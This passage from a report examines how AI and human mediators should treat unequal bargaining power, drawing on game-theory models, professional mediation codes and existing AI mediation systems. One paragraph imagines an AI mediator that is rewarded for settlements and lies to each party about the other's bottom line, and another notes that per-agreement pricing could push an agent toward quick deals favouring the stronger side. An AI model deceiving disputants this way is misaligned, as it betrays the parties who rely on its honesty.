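Suppose the gains from trade are large enough that owning half the resource and trading is worth as much as owning all of it with nobody to trade with. If the countries expected war, each would spend half of its resource on arms. According to the paper's formulas, each would spend a fifth if they expected to settle by Nash's rule and nothing if they expected equal sacrifice. If they expected equal gains, their spending would depend on what each expected the other to do. Neither would gain by arming if the other stayed unarmed, since taking everything would leave it without a trading partner. But if each expected the other to arm, both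 would spend a third.

When trade matters less, all three rules lead to some arming, and equal sacrifice still leads to the least. Nash's rule leads to some arming no matter how large the gains from trade are.

A retailer and a supplier who depend on each other's business may be in a similar position, but the countries in this model settle only once. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that the results may not hold if the parties must divide the resource again, because the winner of a war could then avoid the cost of arming for every future negotiation.

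### When the parties hide their strength

In these models, each party can see how heavily the others are armed. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) considers parties that arm in secret. A party that has armed does not know whether its opponent has too, so it may demand a lot and end up in a fight.

Direct talks make a fight less likely once the parties have armed. But the risk of having to fight another armed party is the main thing that discourages arming. Talks reduce that risk, so more parties arm, and in this model the total number of fights goes up.

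A mediator who hears from each side in confidence can avoid this. Suppose the prize is worth $100,000, a fight would destroy $20,000 of it, an armed party beats an unarmed one seven times out of eight, and arming costs $14,000. Without talks, by the paper's formulas, each side arms 60% of the time and 36% of disputes end in a fight. Direct talks increase both figures. The best possible mediator reduces them to 53% and 25%.

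If neither side has armed, this mediator proposes an equal split. If only one has, it usually proposes 70/30, but about 7% of the time it proposes 50/50. If both say they have armed, it proposes 50/50 about 12% of the time and otherwise abandons the talks. An armed party that receives a 50/50 proposal doesn't know whether its opponent is armed, so it accepts. The risk that the mediator will abandon the talks stops unarmed parties from pretending to be armed.

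Armed parties must get better terms than unarmed parties, or they would refuse, but on average they get exactly what they could expect from fighting, with no share of the gain from avoiding it. This keeps the reward for arming as low as possible. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a mediator who only wants to settle the dispute at hand discourages arming just as effectively as one whose job includes preventing it, if neither mediator has money or inside information to work with.

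An AI mediator could follow such a procedure, but commercial ones may struggle to. A vendor that advertises its settlement rate will not want its system to deliberately abandon talks. And a system that explains its reasoning to both sides might reveal the information the method depends on hiding.

### Does an advantage grow?

Bargaining power can also grow without anyone trying to influence the mediator, because profits from one deal can pay for a better fallback in the next.

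Suppose the retailer and the supplier renegotiate every year. The total stays at 100 and their fallbacks always add up to 50, as in case 1. This year the mediator splits the surplus and they get 65/35, a gap of 30. Let the gap between next year's fallbacks be *k* times the gap between this year's shares. Splitting the surplus always makes the gap between the shares equal the gap between the fallbacks, so the gap between the shares is multiplied by *k* every year.

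| *k* | This year | Next year | The year after | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 / 35 | 57.5 / 42.5 | 53.75 / 46.25 | 50 / 50 |
| 1 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 |
| 1.2 | 65 / 35 | 68 / 32 | 71.6 / 28.4 | 75 / 25 |

In the last row the gap stops growing after three years, when the supplier's fallback reaches zero.

These values of *k* are made up. In reality *k* would be high if the retailer used its extra profit to develop its own brand or buy up competing shops, and low if new retailers entered the market or its owners spent the profit on themselves. So a power-sensitive rule doesn't always entrench power, and a small advantage may fade even if the mediator reflects it in full.

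The rule still makes a difference, because if the mediator passes on only part of the fallback gap, next year's gap is multiplied by that fraction too. In Anbarci and Feltovich's first experiments, people who bargained without a mediator passed on about half. If *k* is 1.2, the gap would then be multiplied by 0.6 each year and would soon disappear. An AI mediator that split the surplus exactly would pass on the whole gap, which would then grow by 20% a year. Equal division would close the gap at once, as long as the retailer accepted it and had no other source of strength.

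Fighting may entrench power more than settling does. Skaperdas argues that the winner of a war can use what it captures to arm further, while a settlement tends to leave the parties' relative positions as they were. He adds that winning in court can deter later lawsuits. But in his formal model, a party's share of one settlement doesn't help it arm for the next, so the model cannot show whether a series of unequal settlements would widen the gap in power over time.

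### One system in many disputes

An AI mediator might strengthen both effects by applying one rule to thousands of disputes. The case for this is theoretical, since neither the models of arming nor the bargaining experiments include a mediator with many clients.

One argument is that parties prepare more when they are sure that preparation will get them a better settlement. In Skaperdas's model, γ can also stand for the probability both sides assign to a settlement that reflects their strength rather than an equal split. If human mediators are evenly divided between the two approaches and the parties don't know which kind they will get, γ is ½ and each side spends $12,500. If everyone switches to an AI mediator known to reflect strength, each side spends $25,000. If the AI mediator is known to divide equally, and both sides would accept that, they spend nothing. So using one system everywhere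 can raise or lower spending, depending on its rule. If the system were as sensitive to power as human mediators are on average, spending in this model would not change.

Large firms would probably also learn the rule faster. Unlike a supplier with one dispute, which has to guess, a retailer with hundreds can compare the proposals it receives or run invented disputes through the system to see what changes them.

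Another argument is that a widely used rule affects the parties' fallbacks, because a supplier's alternative to one retailer is often another retailer with the same AI mediator. Suppose a retailer and a supplier are dividing 100. The retailer's fallback is 40, and the supplier's is half of what it would get from the next retailer, because switching takes time. If every retailer uses equal division, the supplier gets 50. If only this retailer changes to giving each side its fallback and splitting the rest equally, the supplier's fallback is 25 and it gets 42.5. If every retailer changes, the supplier's fallback drops to 20 and it gets 40.

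Liang and Xu found differences between vendors' models, which is indirect evidence that one system can shift many bargains in the same direction, but they didn't test whether firms prepare differently in response.

### Useful alternatives

A defender of power-sensitive rules can reply that bargaining power doesn't always come from force. A supplier that finds new customers, or a worker who learns a new trade, has a better fallback if talks fail, and a mediator that ignores fallbacks makes these efforts less rewarding.

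The strength of this reply depends on what the effort produces. Suppose the supplier in case 1 could spend 8 a year on an online shop that would raise its fallback from 10 to 30. If the mediator splits the surplus, the supplier's share rises from 35 to 45, so the shop is worth building. But as long as the supplier keeps selling through the retailer, the shop only improves its bargaining position and adds nothing to the 100 they earn together. Under equal division the supplier wouldn't build it, and nothing would be lost unless the supplier later needed somewhere else to sell.

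Suppose instead that the supplier can develop a better product, which costs 7, adds 10 to what the two earn together and raises the supplier's fallback by 6. The supplier gains 8 if the mediator splits the surplus, but only 5 under equal division, so equal division prevents an improvement that is worth more than it costs. The reply is therefore strongest for investments that are valuable both in the deal and outside it. Economists who study why firms own what they own have long been interested in how bargaining affects such investments, and Anbarci and colleagues suggest comparing bargaining rules in that setting too.

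The online shop also protects the supplier if the retailer goes bankrupt or treats it badly, a benefit these sums don't include. The weaker party usually needs such protection most.

### When the stronger party would rather fight

A rule that discourages arming does little for the weaker party if the stronger one refuses to settle. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, show that the stronger party can refuse even when the settlement reflects power. They consider lawsuits, strikes, lobbying and wars, where parties prepare in advance and spend more only if they fight. For instance, a union builds up a strike fund and a firm stockpiles goods.

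Once they have prepared, both sides would rather settle. But a much stronger party may do better by committing itself to a fight before anyone prepares. Here is one case from their model, with a prize of $100,000 and very unequal parties:

| | Settlement that splits the surplus | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party's share or chance of winning | 64% | 91% |
| Stronger party's spending | $17,000 | $20,000 |
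| Weaker party's spending | $17,000 | $9,000 |
| Stronger party keeps, on average | $47,000 | $71,000 |
| Weaker party keeps, on average | $19,000 | −$300 |

If the weaker party expects a settlement, it prepares as much as the stronger one, because preparation improves its terms. If it expects a fight it will probably lose, it hardly prepares, and the stronger party wins with less effort. The weaker party would then do better to give up its claim.

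An equal split with no preparation would give the stronger party $50,000, which is more than it keeps when the mediator splits the surplus but much less than it can expect from fighting. The weaker party would be far better off with the equal split, but only if the stronger party could not commit to a fight. Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that governments can reduce conflict by making the parties more equal beforehand, for example through the way courts treat unions and employers.

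*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2017) provides some experimental evidence on refusals. When participants made their own demands, fights were more likely between parties of unequal strength. When they instead received an outside proposal, the likelihood of a fight did not depend on the balance of power. That proposal followed Nash's solution and so gave the stronger party more, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict*. Participants never received an outside proposal that ignored strength, so the experiment cannot show how many more fights such a proposal would have caused.

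## What do mediators' professional ethics require when power is unequal?

A government can make two parties more equal before a dispute starts, but a mediator usually arrives afterwards and has to work within a professional code. These codes give detailed guidance on how to treat a weak party but very little on how much that party should get.

### What the codes require

The main American code for mediators in every field is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first principle is self-determination, which means that each party decides voluntarily and without coercion, and makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. Mediators must also be impartial, meaning free from "favoritism, bias or prejudice", and must withdraw if they can't be.

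The code also requires procedural fairness. For instance, if a party has trouble following the options, the mediator should look for adjustments that would help. But the code doesn't mention unequal bargaining power, and it doesn't require the terms to be fair. In case 1, where the supplier could earn 10 without a deal, the mediator would breach no standard if the retailer took 89 of the 100, as long as the supplier understood the deal and nobody coerced it.

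Divorce mediators have stricter duties, because one spouse may fear the other or depend on the other for money. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), the mediator must meet each party alone and ask about abuse, financial pressure and anything else that might stop them from speaking for themselves. If only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the disparity and may pause the session, bring in a support person or end the mediation. The grounds for stopping also include an agreement the mediator reasonably believes is "unconscionable or unsafe". In contract law, an unconscionable deal is one so one-sided that a court may refuse to enforce it. This standard limits only extreme outcomes, so it wouldn't help a mediator choose between a 65/35 split and a 50/50 one.

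The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which deals with wars and political conflicts, distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. An impartial mediator runs a balanced process, treats everyone fairly and has no material interest in the result. But a UN mediator must also uphold certain principles, and cannot endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if both sides want the amnesty.

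The UN also warns that negotiating only with armed groups may signal that violence is rewarded, and encourage others to take up arms to join the talks. This is the arms-building problem again, except that the reward is a place in the talks instead of a larger share. The UN recommends consulting people outside the armed groups and strengthening the negotiating skills of parties that need it. It gives no advice on how much military strength should affect the settlement.

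### When the duties conflict

Suppose Rich offers Poor $100 of the $1,000 in mediation, and Poor wants to accept. A mediator who respects self-determination would let Poor decide. But Poor has hardly any choice, so it is doubtful whether the decision is free in the sense the code requires. If the mediator instead urges Poor to hold out for more, Rich can complain of favouritism.

Stopping the mediation doesn't clearly help, because Poor would then get nothing. When a divorcing couple's mediation ends, they can go to a judge, who may order a fairer division than the one the weaker spouse was about to accept, but Rich and Poor have no judge. Withdrawing would protect Poor only if the prospect of losing $900 made Rich improve the offer, and the mediator would then be using a threat on Poor's behalf.

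### Is the mediator responsible for a fair result?

The best-known argument over this question took place in the Vermont Law Review in 1981. Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar at MIT, wrote *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* about mediators in environmental disputes, such as those over dams and power plants. He pointed out that settlements in these disputes affect many people who take no part in the negotiations, including people not yet born, and that the damage may be irreversible. He concluded that mediators should accept responsibility for protecting those people's interests and for making agreements as fair and stable as possible.

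Joseph Stulberg, a mediator, replied that this would destroy what makes mediation work. Parties tell a mediator things they would never tell each other, because the mediator has no stake in the terms. If the mediator prefers a particular outcome, the parties have to bargain with the mediator too, and they have good reason to be guarded. Stulberg thought neutrality itself kept mediators responsible.

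Stulberg's point about candour is serious, but it doesn't apply only to mediators who pursue fairness. The retailer in case 2 gains by exaggerating its fallback whether the mediator splits the surplus or uses equal division with the participation condition. Any mediator who uses what the parties reveal to calculate a proposal gives them a reason to lie, whether or not the formula reflects power. Stulberg's argument therefore gives more support to mediators who make no proposal than to those who propose 65/35.

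Susskind's case is strongest when a deal affects people outside the negotiation. If the retailer and the supplier earn their 100 by polluting a river, neither an equal split nor a split of the surplus gives the people downstream anything. If the deal affects only the two firms, a defender of Susskind's position would have to explain why the mediator's idea of fairness should override terms both would accept.

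### Should some disputes go to court instead?

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss thought the problem lay in settlement itself. In *Against Settlement* (1984), he argued that a poorer party is likely to settle for less because it may be unable to gather the information it needs to predict the verdict, may need the money at once, or may be unable to pay for a trial.

The claimant from the earlier example can expect $40,000 from a trial, while the company can expect to lose $80,000, so splitting the difference gives a settlement of $60,000. If the claimant is poor and waiting for the verdict would cost another $20,000 in high-interest loans, the claimant's fallback drops to $20,000 and the settlement to $50,000, although the legal case is just as strong. An AI mediator that accurately forecast settlements would include this $10,000 loss in its proposal.

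Fiss accepted that wealth matters in court too, but thought a judge could reduce its influence, for example by questioning witnesses. A mediator who is supposed to stay neutral has less freedom to do this.

Luban describes an especially plain case of pressure to settle. A stewardess sued an airline for racial discrimination and asked for $20,000 in back pay. The airline offered $450. She refused and lost at trial, and the airline then tried to recover its costs under a federal rule meant to encourage settlement. The Supreme Court didn't allow this, partly because defendants could otherwise make token offers to frighten weak plaintiffs.

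Fiss's second objection applies even when the parties are equally strong. He thought courts exist to give meaning to public values as well as to end quarrels, so "parties might settle while leaving justice undone". Luban says the parties lose *voice*, the chance to argue a principle in public. His example is a woman who was refused a partnership at a law firm. She won a Supreme Court ruling that partnerships can be sued for sex discrimination, but then settled, so no court ever examined how the firm promoted people, a loss that no formula for dividing the money could have made up for.

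But Luban also sees why people with principles settle. A group that wants to save a wilderness may accept protection for part of it, because losing in court could mean losing all of it. Luban offers no solution to this dilemma, in which compromising partly abandons a principle but refusing to compromise may be the surest way to see it defeated.

In *For Reconciliation* (1985), Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer rejected Fiss's premise that settlement trades justice for peace. They argued that people often find justice by repairing a relationship themselves. This argument applies better to neighbours and business partners than to the stewardess, who was up against a large company. A more practical reply to Fiss is that many people who settle could never have afforded a trial, so they are not giving one up.

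### Mandatory mediation

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) examined California's requirement that parents try mediation before a court would hear a custody dispute. Grillo argued that this could harm women. Mediators steered couples away from anger and past wrongs and towards future arrangements, so a wife might be unable to raise her husband's past behavior. A woman who cared greatly about preserving relationships could also concede too much to a man who didn't. In some counties, the mediator could exclude lawyers from the sessions and recommend a custody arrangement to the judge if the parents failed to agree.

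Grillo saw more promise in voluntary mediation. Joshua Rosenberg replied in *In Defense of Mediation* (1991) that bad mediators, rather than mandatory mediation itself, caused many of the faults she described, and that court is hard on the same women. The two positions are partly compatible. Better training could stop a mediator from silencing an angry wife, but it would not protect her if she refused to agree and the mediator then advised the judge.

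Courts in England have been able to order parties to attempt mediation or another alternative to trial since Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil, as Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* explains. If a court ordered people to use an AI mediator, their right to reject its terms would matter more than in a process they chose, and the system would have to make refusing easy.

### What mediators say they do

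Practitioners still disagree over the question that divided Susskind and Stulberg. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, who averaged 13.6 years of experience. One had handled a divorce in which the husband wanted to leave his wife with nothing. The mediator pressed the husband until the couple reached what the mediator considered a fair agreement. A divorce mediator in the same study thought that pushing an agreement was overstepping: "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?"

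Mediators in business disputes and small-claims courts were more directive, while those in divorce and workplace disputes mostly left solutions to the parties. Six of the 21 mediators offered recommendations near the end of the talks. These are mediators' accounts of their own work, so they are better evidence of what mediators consider proper than of how settlements turn out.

Thirteen of the mediators met privately with each side. In such meetings, a mediator can ask a party whether it could really pay what it is offering or would really do better in court. Mediators call this *reality testing*. It can shift the terms in either direction, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose the supplier in case 1 wrongly believes it could earn 30 at the markets. If both sides think in terms of splitting the surplus, they are heading for 55/45. A mediator who shows the supplier that the true figure is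 10 moves them to 65/35. The same kind of question could lead the retailer to admit that switching brands would be expensive, which would help the supplier.

Luban mentions experiments by Howard Raiffa in which people overestimated the value of their own case even when told to be disinterested. If both sides overestimate their fallbacks by the same amount, correcting both leaves an equal split of the surplus unchanged, but correcting only one changes the split. An even-handed mediator therefore has to test both sides' estimates equally hard, which is difficult when one side has much more legal help than the other.

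Advice has similar effects. If an accountant shows the supplier how to earn 20 without the retailer instead of 10, splitting the surplus gives the supplier 40 instead of 35, even though the mediator who suggested seeing an accountant proposed no terms. The family code encourages this kind of help, and requires mediators to tell people without lawyers that they should get independent legal advice. So a mediator can help a weaker party considerably without taking a position on fair shares, but only if that party has better alternatives to discover.

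An adjournment gives a party time to get advice or calm down, but it also favours whichever side is hurt less by waiting. Withdrawal is riskier still. In case 1, it leaves the supplier with 10 instead of the 35 it would get from splitting the surplus.

The hardest cases in the interviews involved domestic abuse. One mediator held a session that seemed to go well, and learned only from a later message that the husband had accused his wife of verbal abuse. Another sometimes accepted such cases because the victim wanted a quick divorce and was willing to give up money that a court might award. A strict rule against mediating these cases would protect the victim's legal rights but keep them married longer. A mediator who accepted such a case would have to be confident that the choice was the victim's own.

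### Which duties carry over to software?

Impartiality is the easiest duty to test in an AI mediator, because developers can swap the parties' names and check that the proposal stays the same. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, a paper on alternative dispute resolution by Sullivan, Shack and Henry, gives the example of a chatbot that might suggest a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer with a name like Tamika, but $82,485 if the name were changed to one like Todd. The codes prohibit this kind of bias.

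But an AI mediator that splits the surplus would pass this test, and so would one that divides the whole 100 equally, because both apply one formula to everyone. Requiring a mediator to be impartial therefore doesn't settle whether the retailer's other brand should count.

Confidentiality causes an unexpected problem for power-sensitive rules. Under the Model Standards, a mediator who learns something in a private meeting may not pass it on, even indirectly, without that party's consent. Suppose an AI mediator hears each side's fallback in private, announces that it always splits the surplus equally, and proposes 65/35 in case 1. The supplier knows that its own fallback is 10, so it can work out the retailer's:

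2 × 65 − 100 + 10 = 40.

If the talks continue, the supplier will know the lowest offer the retailer could accept. Equal division with the participation condition reveals less in case 1, because 50/50 shows only that the retailer's fallback is no more than 50. In case 2 it proposes 60/40, which reveals the fallback exactly. The developer could keep the rule secret, but the United Nations wants mediators to be open about the norms that guide them, and parties can hardly consent to a rule they don't know. It would be better to explain the rule and the risk at the start and ask both sides to agree.

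The duty of honesty is simpler to apply to an AI mediator. An American Bar Association opinion from October 2025 bars lawyers who mediate from deceiving the parties about each other's bottom lines, according to Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*. A system that its developers reward for settlements might do this, for example by telling the supplier that the retailer will never take less than 70 when the retailer has said no such thing. The opinion is addressed to lawyers, so a vendor that isn't a lawyer would have to adopt the duty voluntarily.

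The Model Standards also discourage fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement, and prohibit mediators from undermining the parties' self-determination to raise their settlement rates. Software firms, however, often charge for results. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an AI agent priced per agreement may aim for quick agreement and favour whoever is best placed to decide quickly. That could well be the party with more lawyers and less to lose.

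Screening and withdrawal are the hardest duties to transfer to an AI mediator. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched, but did not build, an AI agent that would interview people privately and flag the risk of abuse. They worried that the agent could misjudge both parties, because an abuser might seem calm and cooperative while a frightened victim seemed incoherent. If the agent stopped the process whenever it detected danger, it would also block victims who wanted a quick way out. A system that can detect a problem but can't refer people to a lawyer, a shelter or a human mediator can do only part of what these duties require.

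The interviewees disagreed about whether AI should suggest terms at all. One welcomed an AI that could tell people their chances in court, because she felt she couldn't do so herself. Another described a negotiation that got stuck on a settlement figure an AI had suggested. The parties were still formally free to refuse it, but a figure from a machine may carry more authority than it deserves, so the choice of formula behind it matters more.

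### Do the new AI guidelines mention power?

Professional bodies have begun to write rules for AI in mediation. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) cover the risks of AI and its use by mediators, parties and institutions, and include a sample statement for disclosing AI use. They apply to systems that generate content, not to programs that follow fixed rules. They would therefore cover a chatbot that drafted a 65/35 settlement, but presumably not a calculator that reached the same split by Nash's formula.

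Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a mediator's column about applying the guidelines, lists their main concerns as party autonomy, confidentiality, neutrality and a balanced process. The column discusses power under the last of these, noting that one party may have sophisticated AI tools when the other has none, or may use AI-assisted analysis to pressure someone without a lawyer. The columnist adds that if one side's brief is longer and more polished, an AI summary may give its version too much weight. These are all ways AI could add to a party's power. The column doesn't address how far a proposal should reflect the power a party already has.

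The columnist thinks a mediator should not ask AI for the fairest result or the best settlement, and should use AI-generated proposals only as private preparation. That would rule out a system that proposes terms directly to the parties. It would not entirely avoid the question of power, because the columnist allows mediators to ask AI for a range of options. In case 1, for example, a list of options from 60/40 to 80/20 already favours the retailer.

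Later guides also mostly concern the process. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* surveys recent ones, including a November 2025 guide for mediators in Portuguese-speaking countries and a draft code from the International Mediation Institute, and finds that they agree on human supervision, understanding the tool, confidentiality, transparency and checking for bias. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* recommends that mediators support self-determination by disclosing the technology, getting everyone's informed consent and letting people opt out. A retailer and a supplier could give informed consent to a formula that reflects bargaining power or to one that ignores it, so these steps don't favour either formula. But consent would mean more if the disclosure included the formula as well as the name of the software.

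In March 2026, McLaughlin, in *AI and Mediation*, put three unresolved questions to a panel at UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission:

- If an AI generates the structure of a settlement and the mediator presents it almost unchanged, is that preparation or intervention?
- Does access to AI create a new power imbalance, and should both sides get the same access?
- Is AI mediation still mediation, if part of what makes agreements last is the experience of being heard?

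McLaughlin points out that telling a party its opponent uses AI doesn't give that party the same capability. Equal access to AI would address this new advantage, but the retailer would still have its other brand.

The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding law here. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. According to the Act's recitals, systems used in alternative dispute resolution count when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a signed settlement normally does. An AI mediator that predicts what a court would award seems to fit this description well, but one that only splits the surplus between two firms may not, since it needn't apply any law.

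The Act's duties for these systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The duties include risk management, good data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A vendor could meet all of them whether its system proposed 65/35 or 50/50 in case 1.

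## How do today's AI mediators treat power in two-party disputes?

Neither law nor professional codes specify which formula vendors should use, so existing systems differ. Some start from what the parties say they would get by walking away, and others from what a court would probably award. Most language models that mediate have no stated baseline.

### Mediator.ai

Mediator.ai is a commercial product built on Nash's formula. Ian Clarke, who created the Freenet file-sharing network, launched it on April 20, 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026). In *Show HN*, his announcement on the programmers' forum Hacker News under the username "sanity", Clarke traced the idea to a prenuptial agreement negotiated with a human mediator eight years earlier. The meetings had been useful, but there was no systematic way to turn them into a final text. Nash's formula offered one, but it needs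 a number for how much each party values any set of terms, and even experts struggle to produce those numbers for a complicated deal.

The system gets around this in several steps:

1. A language model interviews each party privately about what it wants.
2. The model compares draft agreements in pairs and judges which one each party would prefer. Clarke found that language models are bad at putting a number on a draft but good at comparisons, and many comparisons together give an estimate of the numbers.
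3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising drafts, searches for the one with the highest product of gains.
4. The parties see the best draft, and either can refuse it.

The second step is the hardest to get right. If the system turns comparisons into scores the way chess ratings are computed from wins and losses, one draft scores far above another when the model prefers it nearly every time. But anyone would choose $101 over $100 every time, although the extra dollar hardly matters. Such scores measure how clear a preference is but not how much it matters, which Nash's numbers measure using choices between gambles.

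Clarke said that the system looks for agreements both sides prefer to walking away, and that it should let one side come out clearly ahead if the other side's preferences allow it. The baseline is therefore each party's fallback as that party describes it. If the retailer and the supplier in case 1 described their fallbacks honestly, the system should propose something close to 65/35.

One reader nevertheless told sanity that the tool didn't "seem to have any notion of power". The reader was thinking of a person who doesn't care about something but can veto it. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $100 a month to keep a dog but needs a signature from a flatmate who doesn't mind dogs. If they have no other issues to settle, Nash's rule has the tenant pay the flatmate $50 a month for signing. Another reader replied that the objection was backwards, because Nash's rule explicitly takes unequal power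 into account. The second reader was right about the mathematics, but the first reader's real complaint, that the rule rewards power regardless of where it came from, still stands.

In Mediator.ai's own example, Maya and Daniel own a bakery equally. Daniel does the baking but has also taken another job, which pays the rent on their shared apartment. Maya now wants 70% of the business, and Daniel wants to stay at 50/50. Mediator.ai proposes 60/40, with a way for Daniel to get back to 50/50.

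Several readers thought the system had split the difference. The result alone can't confirm this, because 60 is the midpoint of 70 and 50 but is also what Maya would get from splitting the surplus if her fallback were worth 20 points more than Daniel's. A reader who sided with Daniel asked the relevant question, whether Maya could replace her baker more easily than Daniel could replace his business manager. Maya should have asked for 90% if the system averages demands, but her opening demand shouldn't matter if it uses fallbacks.

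Clarke thought the other terms were more interesting than the split. They included a salary for managing the business and a "shotgun" clause, under which one partner names a price and the other must either sell at that price or buy. The clause favours whoever has more cash, even though it looks even-handed, and a mediator that looks only at the percentages would miss this. Suppose the bakery is worth $200,000, so Daniel's 40% is worth $80,000. If Maya knows that he can't raise money, she can name a price that values the whole bakery at $125,000. Daniel could buy her 60% for $75,000, which would be a bargain, but without the cash he has to sell his share for $50,000.

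Clarke said the tool probably isn't useful when one side expects to win outright, and wanted to test it on less serious disputes before letting divorcing parents use it.

Researchers are building similar baselines into systems for AI agents that negotiate with each other. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) argue that a model trained on past human deals copies people's mistakes. Their method steers the model's output towards Nash's solution while requiring that each side get at least its outside option. This corrects for poor bargaining but, by design, the results still reflect the parties' unequal starting positions.

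### Proposing what a court would award

Sometimes the law determines the fallback. Suppose two people put $80,000 and $20,000 into a house and are separating with $200,000 of equity. Returning the deposits and splitting the rest equally would give them $130,000 and $70,000. Dividing the equity in proportion to the deposits would give them $160,000 and $40,000, and dividing it equally would give them $100,000 each. If a court would treat them as equal owners, the person who paid more has no better fallback than the other, though that may feel unfair.

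Some systems therefore propose what a court would probably decide. In the 1990s, the Australian researchers Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow and their colleagues built Split-Up, which predicted what percentage of a couple's property a judge would give each spouse. It combined legal rules with neural networks trained on 103 Family Court cases. In 2020, Australia's legal aid bodies used government funding to launch Amica, an online service for couples who are separating on fairly good terms. It suggests a division based on the couple's circumstances, how courts usually handle such cases, and what similar couples have agreed.

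In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser explained why such predictions matter. They argued that although few divorce cases reach a judge, the law gives each spouse a *bargaining endowment*, because both know roughly what they would get if they failed to agree. A spouse who could expect half the property in court has little reason to accept a tenth of it, however rich or stubborn the other spouse is.

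A legal baseline can therefore replace some kinds of bargaining power. Australian courts consider what each partner contributed, including housework and childcare, and what each will need in the future. A husband with a high salary can live comfortably without a deal, which would help him under Nash's rule, but in court that salary may reduce his share because his wife's needs are greater.

But Mnookin and Kornhauser also listed things that the law doesn't equalise. A trial is uncertain, which is worse for a spouse who can't bear the risk of losing. A trial is also expensive, and one spouse may be better able to pay for it. Either spouse may also bluff. A parent who is terrified of losing custody may give up money to avoid a trial, even if that parent has the stronger case.

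Suppose a couple has $400,000 to divide, a judge would give the wife $240,000, and a trial would cost each of them $40,000. If waiting for the trial would also cost her $30,000 in rent and interest but cost him nothing, splitting the savings from a settlement equally gives her $225,000. She gets $15,000 less than the judge would award because waiting is more expensive for her than for him, as it was for the claimant who needed high-interest loans.

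A tool that proposed the expected judgment would still suggest $240,000. The husband would do better accepting this than going to trial, though he might hold out for more. But a tool that also learns from past settlements, as Amica does, may reflect some of this power. If wives in similar cases had typically settled for $225,000, a tool that gave equal weight to judgments and settlements would suggest $232,500. Couples might reasonably take that number to be their legal entitlement.

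The same approach doesn't work for the retailer and the supplier. No court would order them to do business together, so there is no judgment to predict.

### Mediators without a formula

General-purpose language models can mediate without either kind of baseline. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes a commercial system that makes proposals for both sides to vote on. Many early testers said they would be more comfortable with a human involved, so the company rebuilt the product and now sells it to mediation providers. The human mediator can see the parties' intake chats, their votes and the private feedback they give the AI.

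Voting can make a system sensitive to bargaining power even if nobody programmed it to be. A party with a good fallback risks little by rejecting a draft. If the AI improves the terms for whoever voted no, its drafts will tend to shift in favor of the party with the better fallback, because that party can keep voting no with less risk.

Hale and Gratch's September 2026 experiment is the largest among these studies with human disputants. In it, 164 people played the seller in the quarrel over the basketball jersey, with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. GPT-4o always played the buyer, and GPT-5 wrote the AI mediator's messages. Each side had divided 100 points among the issues to show what it cared about, and both kinds of mediator could see these scores.

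| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |

The differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Sellers' messages contained less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened than before, while human mediators had no reliable effect. When the two sides had very different priorities, sellers also scored more points with the AI than with a human mediator. Buyers' scores improved less, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

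Hale and Gratch did not vary the parties' power. They scored every failed negotiation as zero for both sides, which also removed an advantage the seller would have in real life. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the buyer's money and leaves the hostile review up. By the average seller's priorities, these outcomes are worth about 55 points out of 100. The buyer gets no refund and keeps only the right to complain, worth 14 points.

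This changes how the AI's proposals look, including the one described earlier, an apology from the buyer in return for a retracted review and a 20% store credit. Even if the credit cost the seller nothing, a seller with average priorities would get 54 points, slightly less than from walking away. If the credit counted as a partial refund, the seller would get 35. The proposal might still be fair, since a seller arguably shouldn't profit from already having the money. But a mediator that applied the participation condition to the real fallbacks wouldn't offer such a seller this deal.

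*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system in which language models play both the parties and the mediator. The simulations use 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator drafts a proposal from the facts and the law, and the parties then discuss it for up to five rounds. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations and varied how the parties behaved, what had caused the dispute and whether the mediator could search a legal database.

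With no special instructions, all the parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. The acceptance rate fell to 29% when one party was told to be competitive, and to 11% when all were. It rose to 97% when everyone was told to put the others' interests first. But their average satisfaction was then 53 out of 100, compared with 61 when everyone was told to look for a solution that suited all sides, so a high settlement rate may partly reflect parties giving in.

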